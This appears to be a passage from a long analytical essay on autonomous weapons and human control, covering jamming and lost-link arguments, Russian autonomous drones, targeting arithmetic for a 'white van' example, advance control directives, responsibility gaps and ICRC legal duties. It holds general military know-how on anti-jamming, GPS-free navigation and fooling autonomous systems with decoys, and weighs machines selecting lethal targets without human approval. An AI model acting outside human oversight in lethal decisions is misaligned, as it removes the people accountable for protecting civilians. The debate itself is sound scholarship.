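Armed forces can also respond to jamming by protecting the link. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable that jammers cannot affect, although Bondar notes that it adds weight and reduces payload and endurance. Older drones from Skydio, an American manufacturer, failed in Ukraine because they used fixed frequencies, so the company designed a successor that resists jamming. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reported in October that Russia has put cameras and mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for the others, on the long-range drones it sends against Kyiv.

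Another remedy for jamming replaces satellite navigation without changing how targets are chosen. Russian Geran drones can navigate without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored images, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). A drone that navigates this way to coordinates a person chose is no more autonomous in its targeting than a cruise missile.

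The lost-link argument is weaker when the drone has to search for a target as well as reach one. ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on kit, can detect targets, lock on from 1 km and then operate alone for up to 3 km. Its makers told CSIS that they were working towards a drone that flies out, finds a target and attacks it on its own. One of the experts in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent 200 km on its own might develop an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. He expected operators to keep guiding weapons to the target area even where the weapon does the final search.

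A drone that loses its link 11 seconds before impact is acting on a human decision made seconds earlier, but if it loses the link an hour before impact, the situation may have changed since the decision was made. ARI points out that autonomy is most useful when the link is cut, which is also when the human safeguard is lost, so both sides of the argument rely on the same facts.

### More systems than people

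Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants machines to replace its own soldiers in direct combat. Its officers told CSIS that people tire, suffer from stress and cannot absorb all the data that sensors now collect. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency that relayed the Business Insider report, added that autonomy would leave each operator with fewer decisions to make and might let one person run many systems. Richer forces are also interested. "Today we need both quality and quantity," Pentagon head Pete Hegseth said when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

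How many systems can one person handle? Researchers who study the control of robots use a rough estimate called fan-out:

number of systems = (time a system can run alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

Suppose a drone can patrol by itself for 570 seconds, and its operator then needs 30 seconds to review what it has found and tell it what to do next. Each drone takes up 30 of the operator's every 600 seconds, so one operator can handle at most 20 drones, attending to one while the other 19 run alone.

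Twenty is therefore a ceiling, reached only if the operator never rests, never spends more than 30 seconds on a drone and never has to recall which drone is which. The drones must also need attention in perfect rotation, and nothing ensures that they will. If each one needs attention 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more of the 20 will need it at once about 26 per cent of the time. With ten drones the figure is still about 9 per cent. These percentages leave out the queue that builds up while the operator is busy, so the real position would be worse.

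In combat the requests would not be independent either. Twenty drones flying into the same jamming, or reaching the same enemy column, would all need the operator at once, and the last would wait nine and a half minutes. The formula also treats every interaction as equal, although one may concern a route and another a person who might be a civilian. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) lists workload distribution, trust and shared awareness of the situation among the unsolved problems in designing such teams. All three affect how long an interaction takes.

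If a force builds a more capable drone that can run alone for 1,140 seconds instead of 570, the number one person can control rises to 39. Halving each interaction to 15 seconds also raises it to 39, but the operator then looks at each decision for half as long. A force that reported only the number of drones per operator could therefore hide this loss of scrutiny.

The strength of the numbers argument depends on which tasks the machine takes over. If software handles flying, route-finding and the first sift through the video, each drone runs alone for longer and the operator keeps the decision to attack. Ukrainian officers told CSIS that their long-term aim was to limit human input to engagement decisions, with as much autonomy as possible elsewhere. The argument supports handing over those decisions too when they come faster than any affordable number of people could make them, as with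 the CBU-105 and its 40 skeets. It doesn't support doing so for a patrol that finds one possible target every ten minutes, where a shortage of people might simply mean that the force needs more operators or fewer drones in the air at once.

### The enemy will not wait

A British defence official told the Financial Times, as relayed by Semafor, that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The argument's factual premise is that Russia or China will let machines decide, and its conclusion is that Britain and its allies must then do the same.

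#### Russia

Russian law would do little to restrain the armed forces. Bondar reports that a draft AI law, which the government published for discussion in March 2026, exempts defence and security, although an earlier draft policy referred to a "human-centered approach". Any limits would therefore have to come from the armed forces themselves, though the exemption does not require them to remove people.

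The best evidence that Russia has dropped human control in practice is the V2U, a small attack drone with a range of about 40 to 60 km. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, so an operator could probably communicate with them. Those it recovered that October and November had no modem and no other means of communication. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

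"Likely" seems the right word. Much of the technical evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but a missing modem is hard to explain away. It shows that nobody could recall the drone, but not that the drone chose its own target, because a weapon flying to fixed coordinates needs no modem either. To establish how the target was chosen, investigators rely on the drone's behaviour and its software. They found code listing the kinds of object the system was to recognise and attack, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays reporting by The New York Times. Even in that case, in which the drone killed three people in July 2026, operators sent it to a particular petrol station before it selected a target in the last stretch of its flight.

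Many armed forces could obtain this technology. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the drone's computer was an Nvidia module, which the company does not sell in Russia but resellers supply. More such weapons are probably coming. According to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with autonomously guided drones, and some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator.

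Most of the other Russian systems that Bondar describes keep a person in the targeting decision. In the Lancet's usual sequence, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where people select the target. One Lancet operator described switching on an AI aid for the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the manufacturer's publicity footage of a Lancet strike on a fast Ukrainian naval drone thought a human had probably flown the Lancet to the end. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone maker, has promoted swarms since 2021, yet Bondar found no evidence that anyone has used one in combat. Russia also expects to need nearly a million drone specialists, civilian and military, by 2030, most of them operators, technicians and other applied staff, which suggests that it does not plan to do without them soon.

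Russia is willing to field a weapon that nobody can stop, as the official expected. But where it can maintain a link, it has mostly kept people in control, and has paid for cameras and mesh networks to do so. The lost-link argument explains this behaviour better than a general indifference to human control does.

#### China

There is less public evidence about China. In 2018 Chinese diplomats told UN talks that their country supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. They defined such weapons very narrowly, as ones that nobody can stop once they have started and that teach themselves new abilities beyond human expectations, among other conditions. Even the V2U would probably fall outside that definition, because nothing suggests that it learns in flight. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons,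 but that agreement does not cover any weapon at the tactical edge. The Straits Times notes that security experts in both countries have called for guardrails on military AI. China has fought no recent war from which outsiders could learn how its forces would behave under jamming, so any confident claim about whether it will drop human control is a guess.

#### What would follow

Even if both countries removed people from every decision, their opponents would not necessarily have to copy them. If the enemy's drones attack faster than a crew can respond, the crew needs automatic defences, which the time argument already supports. If the enemy's machines choose targets in a town without human approval, it is unclear what a defender would gain by doing the same. The enemy may just hit more of the wrong things, including its own troops. An army that relies on autonomy also gives its opponent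 something to attack, and ARI warns that adversaries will exploit it with corrupted training data and misleading sensor inputs. Cheap decoys are an obvious example, since an unsupervised machine will keep attacking them until somebody changes its software.

The enemy's actions are a good reason to develop autonomous modes, study them and keep them ready. That supports Al Carns's exception, but not autonomy by default.

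### When there is time and the link works

Suppose a drone finds a fuel truck parked behind a farmhouse. The video is clear and the drone can circle for another 40 minutes, so neither the time argument nor the lost-link argument applies. The operator may be busy with other drones, and the truck might drive away before anyone can check the target. That risk is real, but it comes from having too few operators, and a check is still possible. An enemy who fired at once would gain a minute or two but lose the chance to notice a family in the yard.

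A supporter could object that jamming comes without warning, so a force must equip and train for losing the link. That is a good reason to build target lock into every drone, but it doesn't justify letting the drone decide while the link still works. Ukraine's pilots choose the target themselves, and the software continues alone only if the link fails.

A supporter needs a different argument for leaving the operator out of the fuel truck decision. It would have to show either that the operator's final check catches few mistakes and introduces new ones, or that the people who set the drone's limits beforehand were better placed to decide.

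## The case for deciding in advance, at the design stage

Santoro (2026) argues both points in *Designing Lethal Decisions*. He is a professor of management at Santa Clara University in California who writes about AI governance. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, published his article in April. He wants to keep people involved in military AI but have them exercise most of their judgement earlier, when they decide how a system should weigh one kind of mistake against another.

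### Santoro's argument

Human oversight works reasonably well in traffic management or routine policing, because overseers can see an error, tolerate a delay and reverse the decision. In combat they can often do none of these things. Santoro concludes that a late override is least reliable where the stakes are highest, even though most people insist on having one there.

This conflates high stakes with short time. A strike on the fuel truck behind the farmhouse also has high stakes, but the operator has 40 minutes to look. Santoro states the condition more carefully later in the article, where he rejects reliance on an operator "under extreme time pressure and with no more information than the system itself possesses". That doesn't describe an operator who has time, or one who knows something the system doesn't, such as a radio report that an aid convoy is passing. His argument therefore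 covers fewer cases than its opening suggests.

Santoro's main example is a white van. Intelligence reports have linked a threat to a white van but give few other details, so any white van might be harmless or might carry explosives. Soldiers look at how the van moves, the time of day, how close it is to known threats and whether it behaves unlike local traffic. Santoro disputes the usual view that nobody can write this kind of judgement down. He argues that if the cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, the person is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, which is a poor basis for deciding to kill anyone.

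The dilemma leaves out cues that are systematic but that nobody thought of beforehand. A soldier who sees mattresses tied to the roof of a van will guess that a family is fleeing. An engineer could add that cue to the model next month, but the decision about this van has to be made now. Adding it would also require recorded examples in which someone had established which vans were hostile. How far testing can make up for such gaps is a separate technical question.

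Any method of identifying hostile vans will miss some threats and flag some harmless vans, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Santoro considers the balance a matter for doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability. He wants it fixed before deployment because individual operators under pressure cannot set it consistently. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements, and step in when they see one, rather than second-guess single decisions under fire.

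An article in War on the Rocks argues that if a weapon works better without a person in the loop, it becomes very hard to justify keeping one there for the sake of safety. Only measurements of how people and machines perform can settle whether the weapon does work better that way.

### The white van in numbers

Santoro gives no figures, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose 1 white van in 100 is hostile, and a recognition system flags 90 per cent of hostile vans and 5 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 white vans, the system would flag 90 of the 100 hostile ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About 15 per cent of the flagged vans (90 of 585) would be hostile.

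Designers could choose a stricter setting that flags 60 per cent of hostile vans and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. Of the same 10,000 vans, the system would then flag 60 hostile and about 50 harmless ones, so about 55 per cent of flagged vans would be hostile. But it would miss 40 hostile vans instead of 10. An operator cannot work out which setting is right from looking at one van.

To choose, somebody has to decide how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that the van is hostile. Striking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a mistaken strike. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × the cost of a missed threat. Striking is the less costly choice only if:

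p > cost of a mistaken strike ÷ (cost of a mistaken strike + cost of a missed threat)

If policy treats a mistaken strike as 19 times as bad as a missed threat, the probability threshold for a strike is 19 ÷ 20, or 95 per cent. The probability that a flagged van is a threat is far below that under either setting.

The rule is a simplification. It measures both errors on a single scale of harm and leaves out less drastic options, such as stopping the van at a roadblock. Passing the threshold also does not make a strike lawful, because the law places separate duties on those who plan or decide on an attack.

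#### What people can fix early, and what they cannot

Ministers, lawyers and commanders can settle the ratio of 19 to 1 without seeing a van. They can argue about it for months, which is much better than leaving it to a tired corporal. Santoro's case is strongest on this point.

The share of vans that are hostile, by contrast, changes in the field. In the table, only that share varies, while the flagging rates stay at the first system's 90 and 5 per cent.

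| Share of white vans that are hostile | Chance that a flagged van is hostile | Above the 95% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | No |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | No |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | No |
| 1 in 2 | 94.7% | No, narrowly |
| 3 in 5 | 96.4% | Yes |

Suppose a unit enters a district that most civilians have left, where three white vans in five are hostile. If the software flags a van, that is enough to pass the threshold. Two days later a local truce opens the road, families drive home, and the hostile share of white vans falls to one in ten. The software works as before and the threshold is the same, but one flagged van in three is now harmless.

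The harm from a mistaken strike can also change, and is greater if the van has stopped outside a school. Designers could make the threshold depend on the number of people nearby, if the sensors can count them.

The system therefore needs a current figure for the share, and Santoro does not say where it would come from. If the designers fix it, it goes out of date. If the software estimates it from its own flags, one fault can corrupt both the flags and the estimate. If soldiers supply it, the system again relies on human judgement at the tactical edge, though for an estimate about a district rather than a veto over a single van.

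The monitoring Santoro proposes would help a little. With 1 van in 100 hostile, the system should flag about 12 of every 200 vans that pass. If it flags 22, something has probably changed. But nobody can tell from the count alone whether more hostile vans have arrived or fog has doubled the rate of false flags, and the two require opposite responses. To find out, somebody has to examine individual vans, although they could examine just a sample, and do it afterwards.

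A designer who avoids the calculation by letting a weapon fire whenever its software reports 95 per cent confidence may be misled by that figure, as Devitt (2023) explains in *Meaningful Human Command*. When a ground robot's sensor reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck, the number measures how well the reading fits the model, and the model may not match the world. The figure may be reliable in good light, but in fog the software might mistake every vehicle for a truck, and an enemy could fool it with cardboard wheels.

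Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, recommends combining independent sources of evidence. If 1 van in 100 is hostile, a van flagged once has a 15 per cent chance of being hostile. A second independent sign of equal strength would raise that to 77 per cent, and a third to 98 per cent. But three readings of the same camera image are not independent, and Devitt warns that an inventive enemy can plant false signs in several kinds of data at once.

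### When the situation is new

Santoro argues that novel situations are a reason to rely more on rules set beforehand. Critics object that combat is too varied for any training data to represent it. He replies that if a situation is so new that a model trained on extensive operational data cannot handle it, a single person under extreme pressure is unlikely to do better.

If Santoro is right about the person, the person should not be trusted to order a strike, but it does not follow that the machine should make one. Both could hold fire, an option he never considers. In a truly new situation, nobody knows how often the system flags harmless vans, so nobody can show that the probability of a threat exceeds 95 per cent. When a mistaken strike is far worse than a mistaken decision to hold fire, that uncertainty is a reason to wait.

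Santoro could accept this and, within his framework, write "hold fire if the situation is unfamiliar" into the design. But the software would then have to recognise that a situation was unfamiliar. Devitt notes that people have likened this task to the frame problem, a puzzle about how a reasoner knows which facts are relevant, and that it may be impossible to compute. People also miss signs that a situation is unfamiliar, but a soldier puzzled by the mattresses on the roof can ask somebody about them. Finding out how often operators do this would take experiments and accident records.

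Holding fire can be the riskier choice. For a ship's crew facing a possible missile over open water, a missed threat might be 19 times as bad as a wasted interceptor. The threshold for firing then drops to 5 per cent, so the crew should fire at a contact with a 15 per cent chance of being hostile. The right default for an unfamiliar situation depends on how bad each error is relative to the other, which people can settle beforehand. Santoro's preference for early decisions is therefore still defensible here, although his reply to the novelty objection does not establish it.

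### Instructions for periods without contact

Devitt's main proposal is the advance control directive, in which a commander records what an autonomous system may and may not do during a set period when nobody can intervene. She intends it for situations where a lost link or sheer speed rules out any later human decision. The idea comes from medicine, where a patient can use an advance care directive to record which treatments to withhold if they can no longer decide for themselves.

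Before the system is deployed, lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and operational experts work through scenarios with the commander in a long planning process. They slow down scenarios such as a cyber defence, which happens too fast to follow, and speed up those such as an undersea patrol, which is too slow to hold its supervisors' attention. This planning produces a directive that describes the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather that suit it, the missions it may perform, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. The directive distinguishes functions that the manufacturer designed from behaviour that the commander authorised. It also covers safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and record-keeping. In the field, the system compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, and it sends its records when contact returns.

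A directive for the white van could have stated the ratio of 19 to 1 and the assumed share of hostile vans. It could have expired after six hours, or sooner if traffic rose by a fifth. The traffic condition might have stopped the strikes when the families drove home, and it would have shown the assumption to the person who had to sign the directive.

Devitt also wants commanders to plan for cases where an autonomous system might fail to act. For example, an autonomous vessel might come across a stranded boat full of civilians and have to give away its position to help them. A commander who never considered whether it should help is still responsible if it doesn't.

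The medical comparison also provides evidence against her proposal. Devitt cites extensive research showing that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes in ways that nobody discussed. She answers that designers can restrict a machine to functions people can plan for, and that the machine will keep to its instructions. But keeping to instructions is useful only while the plan fits the situation. She recalls that a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War. Also, unlike a patient who signs a directive about her own body, the driver of the van has not consented to anything.

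Devitt argues that if a particular use of autonomous weapons is justified, it ought to have a signed directive behind it, though she does not claim that such weapons are justified. In her view, a commander who signs after receiving only part of the relevant information, to suit somebody's agenda, has not decided freely enough to bear moral responsibility.

### Synthesized Command and Control

A second proposal would build judgement into the software itself. Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, outlined it in May 2026 in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*. They add an argument against last-minute approval that Santoro does not make. By the time a person is asked to approve a strike, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, so the person can choose only among the options that remain.

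Annett and Giordano's remedy is to treat authority as a continuously engineered property of the system. Engineers would translate a commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape every decision. Their model describes the system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), in which low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission, the acceptable risk and the conditions, much as an equaliser adjusts bass and treble. Near a crowded market, for example, it might damp the system's quick reactions to a suspicious van while keeping the standing rule against hitting civilians at full strength.

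This is closer to a metaphor than a design. The article gives no way of measuring a drone's behaviour as a spectrum, no values for W(f) and no test results. Annett and Giordano also define S(f) in two ways, as the system's resulting behaviour in the text and as supervisory constraints in the caption to their diagram. The idea improves on a fixed threshold because the weights respond to conditions, but somebody still has to decide beforehand how much a crowd or fog should change them.

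The name "Synthesized Command and Control" has also covered very different amounts of human control. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) wanted immediate human evaluation and approval whenever a system designated or engaged a target. They accepted the delay because they believed that only human reasoning could assess proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (April 2026) called for mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds. By May they were calling the rule that no machine may use lethal force without human approval "as obvious as it is wrong". A defence ministry could therefore announce that it had adopted Synthesized Command and Control without revealing whether anyone would approve a strike.

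### Who answers for a mistaken strike

If people make the important decisions months before a strike, it is harder to say who is responsible when the strike goes wrong. Santoro holds that everyone in the chain is responsible, but in different ways. Armed forces distinguish between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. A soldier who hits a van full of civilians after honestly misreading the signs faces different consequences from one who acts recklessly. Santoro would judge engineers by whether they followed protocol or ignored known faults, and procurement officers by how carefully they evaluated what they bought. The same scale would apply to those who test and deploy the system. He believes military justice and the law of armed conflict already contain the necessary distinctions, and governments need only extend them to the new roles.

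Suppose the van was carrying a family, and everyone acted in good faith. The engineer followed protocol, the buyer checked the test results, and the commander stayed within the operating envelope. Each made an honest mistake at worst, so nobody bears serious blame on Santoro's scale. Santoro could fairly answer that an honest soldier would escape serious blame too, but an investigator could ask that soldier what he saw and why he fired.

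Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for harm done by machines whose behaviour their makers can neither foresee nor control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) relates it to the "many hands" problem in business ethics, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses a finer division by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who identify four gaps:

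- nobody deserves blame for the harm;
- nobody can explain the decision to others;
- citizens get no explanation from public institutions;
- nobody was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm.

Santoro's scale mainly addresses blame. Prevention can fail much earlier, when an engineer assumes that the buyer will test the system in fog and the buyer assumes that the commander will not fly it in fog.

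Adding a human supervisor at the end does not necessarily help. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* cites research suggesting that human-in-the-loop rules may encourage rubber-stamping and shift responsibility from designers to front-line staff. This research supports Santoro's wish to hold designers to account.

Another answer is to blame the commander. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), a commander who activates an autonomous weapon had a choice and could foresee that a machine acting alone might make errors. That may be enough for moral blame, but criminal liability requires more. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about cyber weapons, cites an appeal ruling by the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that a superior's knowledge of just any risk, however low, was not enough for liability. The International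 Criminal Court's statute has a broader test of whether a military commander should have known. Even so, a commander may have no warning before a weapon acting at machine speed causes harm.

The engineer would be harder to prosecute. Bo (2024), in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, concludes that negligence cannot make a programmer criminally responsible for incidents in war, although it can for deaths caused by self-driving cars. Recklessness might be enough, but lawyers dispute whether it is under the International Criminal Court's statute. Bo would also require that the programmer could foresee the risk and had a duty to prevent it. Harm caused by mislabelled training data, jamming or a change in enemy tactics may not meet that test. Santoro's engineer who cut corners may only have been negligent, in which case the existing law of war crimes does not apply to him. Military justice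 mainly covers people in uniform, and many weapons engineers work for private companies.

According to the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, Bo suggests that civil liability, product liability or state responsibility may often be more relevant. Victims' relatives pursued such claims after the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the Aegis system, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. In *Koohi v. U.S.*, relatives sued the United States for negligent operation of the ship and the makers of Aegis for design defects. They argued that the defendants were responsible for different reasons and to different degrees, much as Santoro would. American law limits such claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* describes a court-made rule that shields contractors from liability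 for defects in some designs the government selected. Some courts have also extended to contractors an immunity for combat activities.

Weak legal consequences also affect how leaders think about force. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence institute in Hawaii, warns that layers of computation, confidence scores and validation can act as a "moral car wash". Leaders may come to see killing as authorised by the procedure rather than as their own act. Annett and Giordano's *Losing the Loop* lists a similar danger, the diffusion of responsibility across a system's life cycle, as a risk at the level of autonomy where human authority moves to the design stage.

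The most practical remedy is to establish who is responsible for each decision before anyone fires. Devitt suggests that a senior commander should understand the directive for each autonomous capability under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, recommends that operators, commanders and legal advisers document their decisions throughout the life cycle, in a form that independent reviewers can trace. For the white van, such a record would show who chose the ratio of 19 to 1 and who assumed that three vans in five were hostile. It should also show who, probably someone near the road, was responsible for noticing that the families had come home.

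## The case for human judgement at the point of use

In the white van example, somebody has to notice that the families have come home and be able to act on it. Such changes are central to the legal case for keeping human judgement at the tactical edge, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made in an October 2025 position paper and reissued in December with a summary.

### What the user does not know

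A commander who activates an autonomous weapon chooses a type of target, an area and a period, rather than the specific target, place and moment a soldier chooses when firing an ordinary guided missile. As the ICRC's definition implies, the commander probably won't know exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where, or who else it will harm.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places its duties on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, and they cannot pass those duties to a machine. The ICRC therefore holds that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must ensure that every strike it could make would be lawful, not only the most likely one. That duty covers the whole area and the entire time the weapon is active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes.

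That test gets harder as the search area and duration grow. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that civilians will enter any given square kilometre in any given hour. If a weapon searches 100 square kilometres for two hours, there is an 18 per cent chance that civilians will enter its search area. For a weapon that searches 4 square kilometres for 15 minutes, the chance is 0.1 per cent. These figures are illustrative and treat each square kilometre and hour as independent. Refugees follow roads, so a search area with a road through it would be much riskier than average.

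The ICRC says armed forces mostly respect such limits already. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, and almost all of these weapons have a supervising operator who can intervene. Mines are the major exception, with terrible results. The ICRC is worried because armed forces are now adding AI to targeting, developing swarms and widening the range of targets.

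It also objects to weapons whose behaviour the user cannot understand, predict or explain, and compares using one to firing blind. Its main examples are complex swarms and software that keeps learning after launch. An armed force could stop the learning by freezing the software before launch, but that wouldn't make the software any easier to explain.

### Three duties and one launch

Suppose a commander sends a loitering weapon to search a valley for two hours. Its target library contains enemy rocket launchers and utility trucks converted to carry ammunition. The valley's civilians left a week ago. Forty minutes after launch, shelling drives families out of a village beyond the ridge, and they come down the valley in trucks of the same make. Some stop to rest beside a parked launcher.

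#### Distinction

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A rocket launcher is always a military objective by its nature, but a converted truck is one only while its use makes it one. The ICRC warns, in nearly the same example, that a weapon meant for converted trucks could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A commander who could reasonably have expected civilians in such trucks and launched anyway would have carried out an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, which would remove converted trucks from the weapon's target library.

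People are harder to classify than trucks. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses that protection during the theft. The two thefts might look identical to a sensor. Surrender is also ambiguous, because the law recognises no single sign of it. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier putting a rifle down may also look to a sensor much like one about to raise it.

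#### Proportionality

Proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The launcher in the valley is still a lawful target after the families stop beside it. When the weapon was launched, the expected civilian harm from destroying the launcher was close to zero, but now it might be a dozen deaths. The strike may still be lawful if the launcher is about to fire on a city, but probably not if it has run out of rockets and its crew has abandoned it. When activating the weapon, the commander could not have known which of these would be true.

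#### Precautions

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. If they learn that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, they must call off or pause the attack where feasible. "Feasible" means practically possible, given humanitarian and military considerations.

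Suppose headquarters hears about the families by radio five minutes after they arrive. If the weapon has a working link, somebody must stop it or redirect it away from them. Without a link nobody can, and the ICRC then asks whether the commander could feasibly have chosen a weapon that allowed people to step in. If so, the law may have required that choice. Choosing an autonomous weapon doesn't by itself excuse failing to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed.

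The ICRC also says that instructions issued before an attack are not enough on their own, because the duty to cancel the attack continues after they are issued. This is its most direct disagreement with the minimal-intervention principle. An advance control directive of the kind Devitt proposes would help the commander plan, but the commander would still have a duty to respond to news about the families.

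### The minimum ability to intervene

The duty to cancel means little if the person who holds it cannot see or affect what is happening. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, Tim McFarland works out what that person needs. He uses "human intervention" to mean only direct control of a weapon, such as assessing a target, aiming and pulling the trigger, and not the much broader control that armed forces exercise through training, weapon reviews and rules of engagement.

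McFarland finds no rule that fixes a type or degree of intervention. He infers a minimum from the duties themselves, because people must be able to intervene enough to meet whatever obligations they already have. They need two things:

- enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour, and how it is interacting with its targets and surroundings;
- enough ability to change what the weapon does when circumstances change.

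In the valley, headquarters had the information but could not act on it because it had no link. An operator with an abort button and no view of the road could have acted, but would have lacked the information. A force could therefore fit a stop button to every weapon and still not meet McFarland's minimum.

Some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard for how much information and ability to intervene the responsible person must have. McFarland notes that in practice, however, states tolerate missiles that nobody can steer in flight and mines that lie unsupervised for long periods. He proposes a risk management approach, in which the responsible person watches for developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of an unlawful strike and responds to them. Autonomous weapons add risks, including complex software, failure in situations the developers did not prepare for, and a "runaway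 failure" that nobody can stop. McFarland also allows that autonomy may reduce the need for intervention without making an unlawful result more likely.

This standard is flexible, and an armed force that wants to intervene less could take advantage of that. It would estimate the risk itself, probably with its own test data, and then decide how much intervention that risk required.

#### Amoroso and Tamburrini's default

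Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed a stricter model in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). Like McFarland, they reject a single level of control for all weapons, and let the level vary with the weapon and how a force uses it. But they hold that human control must always provide a fail-safe that helps to prevent indiscriminate attacks, secure the conditions for holding somebody criminally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

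Amoroso and Tamburrini make the more stringent levels of control the default because nobody can be certain how autonomous weapons will behave. They allow less control only for listed exceptions where states have agreed internationally that it is sufficient.

Under McFarland's approach, an armed force might justify the valley launch by showing that civilians were very unlikely to arrive. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's, that estimate would not be enough, because other states would also have to accept the exception, which prevents a force from exempting itself. However, states have not agreed on a list of exceptions, so a literal reading would apply the stringent default even to a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile. States would presumably list such defences first, but until they did, the model would be hard for any navy to follow.

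### Whether careful planning can be enough

Supporters of minimal intervention can reply that the law binds people but does not require them to approve every shot. A gun crew cannot recall a shell, yet artillery is lawful. If a commander studies the ground, confines the weapon to a small empty area and switches it off after 15 minutes, that planning may satisfy all three duties without further human action.

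The ICRC's own reasoning supports much of this. It holds that people must make the legal assessment before they activate the weapon, because by definition the weapon then selects and engages targets on its own. It asks for effective supervision and timely intervention "to the maximum extent feasible", and where that isn't feasible it would accept a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism. For the ICRC, then, judgement at the point of use mainly means a commander's informed decision to activate the weapon at that time and place, plus the ability to stop it, rather than separate approval of each strike.

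The ICRC and Robert Work might therefore agree on most questions about a ship's defences against missiles over open water. They would disagree about weapons used near civilians and weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposed limits would rule out the white van as a target, since a van is not military by nature. The limits would also rule out letting the Saker Scout choose infantry targets on its own.

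Narrow limits would have helped in the valley. If the target library had contained only launchers, the search area had been away from the road, and the search had been limited to 15 minutes, the weapon would have finished before the families arrived. But a commander with a working link gains no legal advantage by giving up the ability to use it, and the reply from planning gives no reason to do so.

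### Where the lawyers disagree

States broadly agree that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. The disputes are over how it applies, including what counts as an "attack". The ICRC treats each engagement of a person or object as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. Others could treat the whole operation as one attack, or hold that an attack begins when the weapon selects a target.

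This affects the proportionality calculation. Suppose the weapon destroys three launchers in empty woodland and a fourth, already out of rockets, beside the families. If the two-hour search is one attack, a commander might weigh the advantage of all four strikes against the civilian deaths. In the ICRC's view, the fourth strike must be justified on its own unless the strikes are part of a single concerted action, such as the destruction of an air defence network. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and several other countries have said the military advantage should be judged for the attack as a whole. The ICRC replies that even such an attack must be a finite event with defined limits.

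A second dispute is about which precautions are feasible. The ICRC would compare the autonomous weapon with others the commander could have used. Under a looser reading, only what the commander could still do once the weapon was in the air would count, which would reward a force for buying weapons that nobody can recall. The ICRC has the better argument, because the duty of precaution expressly covers the choice of weapon. But its comparison might still permit a weapon without a communications link where jamming would have disabled every alternative.

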